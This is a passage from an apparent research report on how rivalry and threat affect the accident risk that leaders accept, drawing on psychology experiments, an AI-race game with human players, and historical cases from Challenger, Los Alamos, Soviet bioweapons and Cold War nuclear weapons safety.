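Lerner and three colleagues tested this view on a real threat by surveying 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 in November 2001, after the 11 September attacks. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) describe the procedure in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. A computer randomly assigned each person to an anger, fear or sadness group. People in the anger group wrote about what made them angriest about the attacks, then saw a picture and heard a recording of people in an Arab country celebrating them. The fear group wrote about what frightened them and received a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism. The sadness group wrote about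 what saddened them and learned about a pregnant widow. Everyone then estimated the chance of each of eight events happening in the next year, five of them related to terrorism.

Lerner and her colleagues reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) that fear raised people's risk estimates and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The emotions people already felt followed the same pattern. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003). In a second survey a year later, people's emotional reactions to the attacks still predicted how much risk they saw, Medical News Today (2005) reported.

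Random assignment makes this good evidence that emotion changed people's estimates. Anger made the estimates more accurate, because it lowered them and they were far too high. On average, people put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20% and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003).

The experiment also measured how people judged an enemy, whereas the question here is how they judge their own technology. If fear made a leader think that both a rival's victory and an accident were twice as likely, the two changes could cancel out. If fear raised only the estimate of the rival, the leader would accept more accident risk. Fischhoff and his colleagues offer a small clue. People living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center saw more risk from terrorism than people further away, but not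 significantly more risk from flu, ordinary violent crime or death from any cause. Proximity to a threat needn't make everything else look more dangerous. (The correlation for terrorism was itself weak, at about 0.1.)

Across many experiments, fear is usually associated with caution. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined results from 68 samples and 9,544 people. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22, so fear accounted for about 5% of the variation in how people judged or took risks. Results differed greatly between studies, and most of those differences remain unexplained.

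To a threatened leader, every option looks like a loss, but only five of the combined results came from choices framed as losses. Those five averaged close to zero (−0.05), compared with 0.23 for the 32 results from choices framed as gains. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, a 2015 experiment, found a similar pattern. Pictures of fearful faces made participants more cautious about gains, with no matching change for losses. Angry faces made them gamble so much more over gains that the usual difference between the two framings disappeared.

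The evidence that anger makes people take risks is also less solid than early results suggested. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) made some participants angry and then had them inflate balloons on a screen. Each pump earned five cents, but participants lost a balloon's earnings if it burst. Across three experiments with 248 people in all, anger had no significant overall effect. It increased risk-taking among men by about half a standard deviation and had no significant effect among women. Because the game rewarded risk-taking, the angry men also earned more money.

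Fear's effect may depend partly on how close people feel to the decision. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, more fearful people took fewer risks when they immersed themselves in a scenario, but more risks when the researchers told them to keep a mental distance from it. An official who plans a programme from reports and charts may be more like the second group, although nobody in these studies made that kind of decision.

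Threat therefore has no single effect on how much risk people accept. Frightened people may even refuse a risky form of protection, as many American health workers did when officials offered them smallpox vaccine in 2003. If emotion explains why threatened leaders accept more accident risk, that emotion is more likely to be anger than fear.

### Hearing fewer warnings

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that threat makes people rigid. Drawing on earlier research into individuals, groups and organisations, they argued that people under threat take in less information and rely more on what they already believe. Control also tightens, and fewer people make the decisions. As a result, people fall back on familiar responses, which can help when the danger resembles one they have handled before but does harm when the danger is new.

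This theory, known as threat-rigidity, suggests that fewer warnings will reach the people in charge of a threatened organisation, so they may accept a risk that nobody has measured. It doesn't predict whether the organisation will take more risks, because the organisation may keep to its habits, whether those are testing everything twice or meeting its launch dates.

Compton's decision not to ask the university's president fits the theory. It also fits an ordinary wartime secrecy rule, and Compton himself said he didn't ask because he expected the president to give the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, a historian would need a project whose secrecy stayed the same while the threat grew, to check whether its leaders consulted fewer people.

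### Contests in the laboratory

People also take more risks in contests that don't involve fear of a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reviews earlier experiments in which participants often took bigger risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the prize. In few of those experiments did risky choices both speed players up and add to a danger that built over time, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed one in which they did.

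Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race, and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and also paid more in that round, whatever the competitor did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

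Unsafe choices also gave a player a chance of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The chance equalled the share of their choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. The table gives the main results, along with expected payoffs calculated from the rules for a nine-round race:

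| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the main analysis | 97 | 105 | 136 |
| Unsafe choices, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Payoff to each if both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Payoff to each if both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Payoff from one Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

People facing a 90% maximum did not choose Safe more often than people facing 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would. People's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, did not predict their Unsafe choices either, although the researchers had expected it to. People in the 10% group did choose Unsafe significantly more often, but the researchers added that group later, and about 70% of its members were South African, compared with 23%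 of the 60% group.

The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after these predictions had failed. They used a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by the 338 participants. In this model, a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by *e* to the power *b*.

For players who had just chosen Safe and were at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The model that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), which would raise the same even chance to only 57%. Some of the larger effect may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were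 already inclined to choose Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less robust. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient on a player's lead was −0.296 per step (*p* = 0.048), so a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have about a 57% chance if they were one step further behind. Without adjusting for players' first-round choices, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, however, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

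Even if both effects are real, they are weak evidence that threat distorts judgement. Each player's screen showed their current chance of a setback, so nobody had to estimate it. Copying a rival's Unsafe choice could also be sensible because, as the table shows, a single Unsafe choice beats a player who always plays Safe, and that player can avoid losing only by making one too. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves say that competition changes what a risk is worth to the players. That is much closer to the reasoned trade-off in formal race models than to a lapse in judgement.

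The experiment also couldn't show whether having a rival raises accepted risk, because every participant had one. The rivals were anonymous strangers, and losing to one meant only missing out on a prize. A setback hurt only the player who had caused it, whereas a serious accident with a dangerous technology can hurt people who had no say in the decision. The players were members of the public competing for a bonus of at most £5.

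### Officers and other professionals

Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent the effects that prospect theory describes. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty as among students. In *Do financial professionals behave according to prospect theory?* (2013), private bankers and fund managers also behaved largely as the theory predicts.

The evidence on military decisions is harder to apply. According to a National Academies report, decision-makers typically tolerate more risk as their losses mount, a pattern behind some bank failures. But the report says that whether this happens in combat "has not been studied formally". Hayden and Thomas (1982) surveyed about 300 US Army officers for *Risk, decision frames, and experience* and found them more willing to take risks in combat decisions than in financial ones. Senior officers tended to be bolder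 than junior ones. However, the officers were answering a questionnaire, and combat differs from personal finance in many ways besides the presence of an enemy.

Roblyer (2009) designed a test that comes closer to accident risk because it involves unintended harm from one's own weapons. He asked military officers and defence civilians whether to attack a target when the attack might also kill civilians, and examined whether their answers depended on their side winning or losing. Unlike a historian, the experimenter knows the reference point in advance.

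In a similar experiment, researchers could give officials the same reactor, schedule and safety data, and vary only whether the competing country was an ally or a hostile state. Asking officials to estimate the accident risk separately from their decision would show whether a hostile competitor changed their estimate or how much risk they would accept.

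## The view that deadlines, budgets and secrecy matter more than the rival

If an experiment varied whether the competitor was an ally or an enemy, officials might make the same choice in both cases because they would have the same schedule to meet. People who hold a third view, that leaders mostly cite a rival to justify risks they would have taken anyway, would also expect this result.

The best case for this view combines three claims: that organisations can gradually accept more accident risk even without a rival, that dangerous programmes continue after the threat that started them has gone, and that people exaggerate threats to protect the programmes they depend on. Any one of these could be true while fear of a rival still mattered a great deal.

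### Growing risk without an enemy

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in one of its booster rockets, sealed with rubber O-rings, had failed in the cold. On several earlier flights, hot gas had got past the first ring, but a second ring had held each time, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. The launch was 15 degrees colder than any before it, SmartBrief reports.

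The official inquiry and the press concluded that managers short of time and money had knowingly overruled engineers who wanted to wait, which would strongly support the third view. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) rejected this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* after working through the documents. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineers analysed the damage, the next missions came back safely, and both engineers and managers became convinced that the rings were safe to fly. They then accepted a little more damage, and later a little more. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard.

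In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage didn't alarm people more. NASA treated the Shuttle as a finished vehicle although it was still experimental, and many parts had problems on every mission, so damaged rings did not stand out. Warnings also became weaker. Geraghty describes in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* how advice not to launch below 53°F turned into the remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

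Vaughan's account is in tension with Feynman's finding that working engineers saw far more danger than managers did. The two can be partly reconciled because Feynman asked about the whole vehicle, while Vaughan mostly studied one joint. In both accounts, people at NASA accepted a growing danger without pressure from an enemy.

The case is weaker evidence about deadlines. Vaughan doesn't dismiss them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* lists production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture among the causes of normalisation. But on her account the schedule helped shape what people believed over several years, rather than simply pushing them into a gamble that morning. Waiting for a warmer day might have saved that crew, but everyone would have gone on thinking that damaged rings were safe.

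Challenger gives historians a reason to be careful with wartime cases, since a threatened programme would probably have accepted some of its risks without the threat. But the accident can't show that a rival adds no risk, because the Shuttle had no rival whose effect anyone could measure.

### Los Alamos after Germany was ruled out

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In late 1944 it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

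If fear of a German bomb had been keeping people at work, more of them should have left. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons that colleagues gave Rotblat for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these colleagues thought any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they said so. Rotblat writes that all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

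When Japan replaced Germany as the enemy in these conversations, the scientists who cited it were no longer trying to beat a rival to the bomb. They wanted to shorten a war that the Allies were already winning. Under the threshold formula, the accident risk worth running should have fallen, because the loss that the bomb would prevent had shrunk from a Nazi nuclear monopoly to further months of fighting.

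The Soviet Union is a more awkward case for the third view. Rotblat recalls General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. That was months before anyone had ruled Germany out, so Groves wasn't looking for a new enemy to save his project. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Germany was not the main reason for the project's military head, but another rival was. (Rotblat was writing about forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words.)

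Secrecy also helped keep scientists on the project. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier of allegations that he planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues with similar doubts therefore could not know that he had left because of his, so the fact that only one scientist left the project is poor evidence of how many wanted to.

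Staying on a project also doesn't mean accepting more accident risk in it. Once they no longer thought they were racing Germany, Rotblat's colleagues could have stayed for the reasons they gave and still become more careful at Los Alamos or the Hanford plutonium works.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and some weeks later the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The American fear of a missile gap grew out of these launches. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the Air Force was warning of hundreds of Soviet missiles while CIA analysts put the number at no more than a dozen.

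Air Force projections of the Soviet missile force were consistently higher than those of the other services, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Air Force also stood to receive most of the new American missiles, so this is the pattern one would expect if budgets influence estimates. It doesn't prove that anyone lied, and the Army and Navy had an interest in low estimates because they competed with the Air Force for money.

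Officials had reasons to doubt the missile gap at the time. The CIA memorandum *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'* judged that the Soviets were unlikely to have 200 to 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962 because reaching that number would be so difficult, though it acknowledged that the agency might be wrong. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the larger numbers. After he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him in a secretly recorded conversation that the gap was a "myth" that had done great harm, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

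Officials' response to the correction is stronger evidence for the third view than the exaggeration is. The former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the Air Force had wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles and that the government was planning for 1,000 or more. When the Soviet total turned out to be four, officials asked whether American forces were adequate and decided that they were, but nobody asked whether they were too large.

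The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) objected to treating the missile gap as typical. He argued that the gap lasted about three years, while the United States underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy for much longer. He added that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its 1956–61 level. Neither should have happened if the armed services could reliably protect their budgets by inflating threats.

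I think Wohlstetter's objection refutes the claim that threats are always exaggerated, but not the weaker claim that people are likely to exaggerate them when information is poor and they will benefit from a high estimate. Either way, the argument was about how many missiles to build, so we can learn little from it about how much accident risk anyone accepted in building them.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

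The Soviet Union started developing biological weapons in 1928. At the time, neither Germany nor the United States was its enemy and no other country had such a programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, and a few months later it signed the treaty banning such weapons. Relations with Washington were improving in those years, so the programme was growing while the threat it was meant to counter was shrinking.

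In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Raymond Zilinskas (2016) gives much of the credit for the programme's expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. The state had suppressed genetics for decades, leaving Soviet biology far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure that the quotation is genuine, but he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists for a history published in 2012, and nearly all of them agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the most influential advocate. His chief military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, was defending the existing programme against officers who thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary.

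All the former scientists had been required to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings were crude propaganda, but others believed them. Ken Alibek, once second in command of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that did much of the weapons work, recalls in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement". In December 1991 he toured the former American facilities. At one, in Arkansas, he found thick dust and a notebook dated 1973. A Soviet colonel on the tour stopped the bus to climb a water tower and inspect it. Alibek decided that the most senior officials must have known that the American programme had ended and had kept up the "fiction" to give their staff a sense of urgency. When he got home,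 his superior added a summary to the delegation's report, claiming that the visit had proved the programme still existed.

It is harder to establish whether the leaders believed that the Americans still had a programme. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence saw enough raw intelligence to know that the Americans had stopped. But military intelligence had often given the General Staff inflated figures for American strength, which the General Staff had used to win money from the Politburo. Generals and politicians may therefore have sincerely feared a programme that their intelligence chiefs knew did not exist and would have been using as a pretext. Zilinskas and Alibek are both inferring this, because the documents that would settle the question are still secret.

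Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army had made the story easier to believe by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The 2012 history, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that this deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from the interviews that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These claims could both be right, since the Soviet Union might have broken the treaty anyway but produced more anthrax because of the deception. The history acknowledges that it could not establish why the programme existed, according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Not every threat was invented. The General Staff thought that the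 United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese forces on the border in 1969.

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced most of the victims to a strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the plant, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Sheep died in a village 50 kilometres away.

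Meselson and his colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. An official list drawn up to compensate families has 68 names, but preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax for three of them. The list also omits one unidentified man who died of anthrax. Witnesses put the toll at about 105. The true figure is unknown, partly because the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

The missing filter looks like an ordinary maintenance failure in a plant that should not have been in a city, and there is no sign that anyone weighed it against the danger from the United States. Secrecy then stopped people from learning from the failure. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the army moved production to Kazakhstan. Zilinskas writes that the programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, so the secrecy came from the treaty as well as from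 fear of an enemy.

### Threat as an indirect cause

The strongest objection to this view is that fear of a rival is often one of the causes of deadlines, budgets and secrecy. Ovchinnikov's sales pitch could work only on leaders who were already afraid of the United States. The rules that silenced Rotblat existed because the Allies were at war. NASA owed much of its size and its habits to Apollo, which began as a contest with the Soviet Union.

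Suppose that 80% of programmes with a feared rival get a rushed deadline, compared with 20% of those without one. Suppose also that the risk of a serious accident is 10% in a rushed programme and 2% in an unhurried one, with or without a feared rival. The average risk is then 8.4% for programmes with a feared rival and 3.6% for the others. A historian who compared only rushed programmes would find a 10% risk in both groups and might conclude that the rival made no difference, even though it more than doubled the average risk, entirely by making rushed deadlines more common.

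The reply that threat works through deadlines doesn't explain every case. No enemy set the Shuttle's schedule, and the Soviet programme began without a hostile programme to match. Where the reply does hold, a government can still lower the accident risk by extending the deadline, even if the rival remains just as frightening.

The two readings differ most on what happens when a threat disappears. If the rival was only a justification, leaders can be expected to deny that the threat has gone or to name another enemy, and accepted risk should stay the same until the other pressures ease. If the threat was an indirect cause, accepted risk should fall after a delay, unless a new rival appears. The delay should depend on what the threat had created. A launch date can be changed in a day and a budget may last a year or more, but a secret institute can survive for decades.

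Los Alamos is a poor test because less than eight months passed between Rotblat's departure and the use of the bomb, too little time to tell a delayed effect from no effect. The Soviet programme lasted more than twenty years after Nixon's announcement. That seems too long to be only a delay, although the Cold War continued for most of the period. The programme's last years fit both readings. According to Alibek, Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the destruction of Biopreparat's production capacity as the confrontation with the West ended. The officials who lost those plants then tried to save what was left by citing an American programme that did not exist.

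## The view that a dangerous rival makes people more careful: nuclear weapons safety

On the fourth view, leaders who face a dangerous enemy take more care because they understand that an accident could leave their own country attacked or weakened. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed people who lived downwind, but the Soviet programme carried on. A nuclear accident during the Cold War might have done far more harm to the country responsible. An enemy could have mistaken an accidental explosion for an attack and struck back. Even without a war, public anger might have forced a government to ground its bombers or bring its weapons home from allied countries, which would have weakened it just when it felt most threatened.

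American weapons designers made this argument at the time. In February 1959 Sandia, the laboratory that engineered American nuclear weapons, produced a secret study of how bombs might go off by accident. A young physicist, Carl Carlson, apparently wrote it. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes his warning that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". He also feared a public and diplomatic reaction that would leave American forces less ready to fight.

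The threshold formula shows when an enemy should make people more careful. In the earlier example, the threshold was 20%, the harm from losing to the rival was 100, and the harm from an accident was 50. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the rival mistakes an accident for an attack, and the resulting war would add 1,000 to the harm, the expected harm from an accident rises from 50 to 250 and the threshold falls to 4%. If the rival is also frightening enough to double the harm from losing, the threshold is 8%, still well below the original 20%.

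A more dangerous enemy calls for more care if it increases the harm from an accident by a larger factor than it increases the harm from losing. This is plausible for a nuclear explosion during a crisis, but much less so for a crash that scatters plutonium over a farm, which nobody is likely to mistake for an attack.

### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons to work whenever the right person gives the order, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that deterrence requires high assurance that a country can always credibly threaten to strike. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, his colleague Scott Sagan concludes that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible".

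The two demands conflict because many of the things that stop a bomb from going off by mistake can also stop it from going off on purpose. Suppose a safety switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake in a crash and a 1 in 100 chance of jamming when a crew needs it. Putting two of these switches in a row cuts the chance of an accidental detonation to one in a million, provided they fail independently, but raises the chance of a dud from 1% to about 2%.

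Safety measures can also delay the use of a weapon. A bomb stored in pieces in a bunker is very unlikely to explode by accident, but a surprise attack could destroy it before anyone put it together. If only the president can order the use of the weapons, an enemy might disarm the country by killing the president. A dangerous rival therefore makes it more important that weapons never go off by mistake, since that could start a war, and also that they always work when needed.

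### Sealed bombs and coded locks

In the early American bombs, the nuclear material stayed in a separate capsule until the crew armed the weapon. A Sandia history quoted by the National Security Archive describes this safety as "visible and almost absolute". In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy sealed-pit weapons, which kept the nuclear material permanently inside the conventional explosive that sets it off. These weapons were ready to use at once, but a crash could now scatter plutonium or, at worst, cause a nuclear explosion.

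This change seems to count against the fourth view, because the United States gave up its simplest safeguard to make its weapons quicker to use as fear of a Soviet surprise attack grew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", and in August 1958 an officer told President Dwight Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Carlson was less confident. He considered safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and thought that keeping weapons ready made absolute safety impossible.

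But officials also started to take accidents more seriously in the same years. A Sandia history published by the National Security Archive (2022) lists an Atomic Weapon Safety Board in 1957, an Air Force safety study group in 1957–58 and, in 1958, the first devices that kept a warhead from arming until they sensed the conditions of flight. Sandia analysts also proposed a limit on acceptable risk that would not have changed with the Soviet threat. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the limit was set so that accidental detonations would kill about as many Americans a year, on average, as natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes.

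By early 1959 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also had a two-man policy, under which nobody could handle or arm a weapon alone. Its commander, General Thomas Power, cited the policy as one reason to think an accidental detonation extremely unlikely. The policy guards against a deliberate act by one disturbed or disloyal person but does little about crashes. This report counts such a deliberate act as an accident because the government did not intend it.

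Coded locks, called permissive action links, guard against the same danger by keeping a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, after members of Congress had visited allied bases and found weapons on alert aircraft under very light American guard. Kennedy and his advisers worried at least as much about what allies, thieves or rogue officers might do as about Soviet reactions. The locks also made it easier to justify keeping the bombs in Europe, so they may have helped preserve readiness overall.

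Many commanders disliked the locks because a code from Washington might never arrive if Washington had been destroyed. The Strategic Air Command got them later than the forces in Europe did. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the command then kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years, though the Air Force has denied this. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), submarine crews in 1990 still needed an outside order to launch their missiles, but they could physically launch them without an outside code. Submarines were the hardest forces to reach in a war, so a lock would have reduced their readiness the most.

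### A limit of one in a million

The nuclear part of a bomb sits inside a shell of conventional explosive, which has to go off evenly on all sides to produce a full nuclear explosion. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set the shell off at a single point. Designers try to ensure that this uneven blast produces almost no nuclear energy, which they call one-point safety.

In 1968 the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, chaired by Carl Walske, set numerical limits for the requirement. If the explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT could not exceed one in a million. The bomb's design had to guarantee this without a removable safety device. The committee also required that the chance of faulty components causing a nuclear detonation before launch not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions,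 and one in a million for each accident.

This extremely strict written risk limit dates from a period of serious rivalry, but its timing suggests that accidents prompted it. Walske sent the figures for component failures on 14 March 1968, less than eight weeks after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. The National Security Archive says that crash and an earlier one in Spain triggered the review that produced the new criteria.

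To meet the limit, Sandia developed a system in 1972 that seals a weapon's critical electrical parts behind a barrier with two entrances, each blocked by a device called a strong link. One link closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when it senses the motion of the weapon's expected flight. Each link fails to keep stray electricity out in about one accident in a thousand, so two independent links both fail in about one in a million, as the limit requires. A "weak link" inside the barrier, such as a capacitor that the weapon needs to detonate, is built to fail in a fire before the strong links do. The system entered service in 1977.

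The Soviet Union and the United States also signed an agreement on 30 September 1971 to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and the country whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless or destroy it. They also agreed to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country.

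The agreement is good evidence that enemies can have a common interest in preventing accidents. It is weaker evidence that more fear produces more care, because the two countries negotiated it during détente, when relations were improving. The agreement also let both countries keep every weapon on alert.

### Bombers in the air

From the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command kept up to 12 bombers armed with live nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. According to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, the justification was that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy much of the bomber force on the ground. Three of the flights ended in well-known accidents.

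On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Both were set to "safe", but the break-up pulled out the pins meant to keep them from starting to arm. One bomb parachuted down and went through several arming steps before a single switch stopped it. The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. A nuclear explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). The other bomb fell freely, and its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside.

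Cords called lanyards had pulled out the pins at Goldsboro. General Power had wanted to get rid of them two years earlier, though he argued mainly that other arrangements would work better operationally. Removing the lanyards happened to serve both readiness and safety, and the Air Force was already doing so when the bomber crashed.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in at least two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs went off and contaminated the area with plutonium. Another bomb lay in the Mediterranean for 80 days before the US Navy recovered it.

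On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One of the seven crew died, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice. Its four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris. Clean-up crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water, according to *The Broken Arrow Project*.

The Cuban missile crisis is a fairly good test because the Soviet threat suddenly grew in October 1962 while the aircraft, crews and commanders stayed the same. The Strategic Air Command increased its flights to as many as 75 a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. If each flight was as dangerous as before, the generals accepted about six times the crash risk of keeping a dozen bombers in the air.

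Yet Kennedy became more careful about a different kind of accident in the same crisis. On 22 October he had the Joint Chiefs order the Americans guarding the Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy to destroy or disable them if anyone tried to fire them without his authority. An unauthorised launch would have started a war, whereas a bomber crash probably would not. This is roughly what the formula predicts if leaders expect the enemy to respond to a launch but not to a crash. (A crash that caused a full nuclear explosion could have looked like an attack too, but Power considered that possibility remote.)

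### Why the armed flights stopped

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said a few years after Goldsboro that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion. But when he proposed cutting the flights in 1966, he mostly argued that the country no longer needed them. According to Surf Wiki's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 crash*, he pointed out that radar could now warn of a missile attack, that missiles had taken over much of the bombers' job and that ending the flights would save $123 million a year. The Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides compromised on four armed bombers a day.

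The Thule crash ended the compromise, and the next day the Strategic Air Command ordered the nuclear weapons off the alert aircraft. According to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), senior defence officials had been trying to stop the flights for years, and the accident gave them their opportunity. A later Department of Defense summary of nuclear accidents lists three reasons for ending the airborne alert: crashes, "particularly" the ones at Palomares and Thule, the rising cost, and the arrival of dependable missiles.

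By 1968, *d*, the amount by which the flights reduced the chance of losing, had fallen because missiles in silos and submarines could survive an attack that destroyed the bombers. The Soviet threat had not fallen, and the Soviet missile force was growing quickly. The four daily flights might well have continued for some time if there had been no crashes, since the generals had already won that argument once. But a crash might not have ended the flights without those missiles, since the flights had continued for seven years after Goldsboro, which came much closer to a nuclear explosion than either of the later accidents.

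After the crashes, American diplomats still tried to recover the right to fly nuclear weapons over Spain, which refused, and over Greenland, where Denmark insisted on prior consultation. In October 1969, nuclear-armed B-52s flew again for several days over northern Alaska because President Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to notice an alert, according to Unredacted. Nixon accepted the risk of another crash to send that signal, and nobody had to fear a surprise attack to think the flights worthwhile.

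There was also a safer way to fly the mission that ended in the Thule crash. The aircraft was circling the base so that, if contact with the missile warning radar was lost, its crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. By 1969, crews were doing the same job without nuclear weapons aboard.

### When safety devices cause accidents

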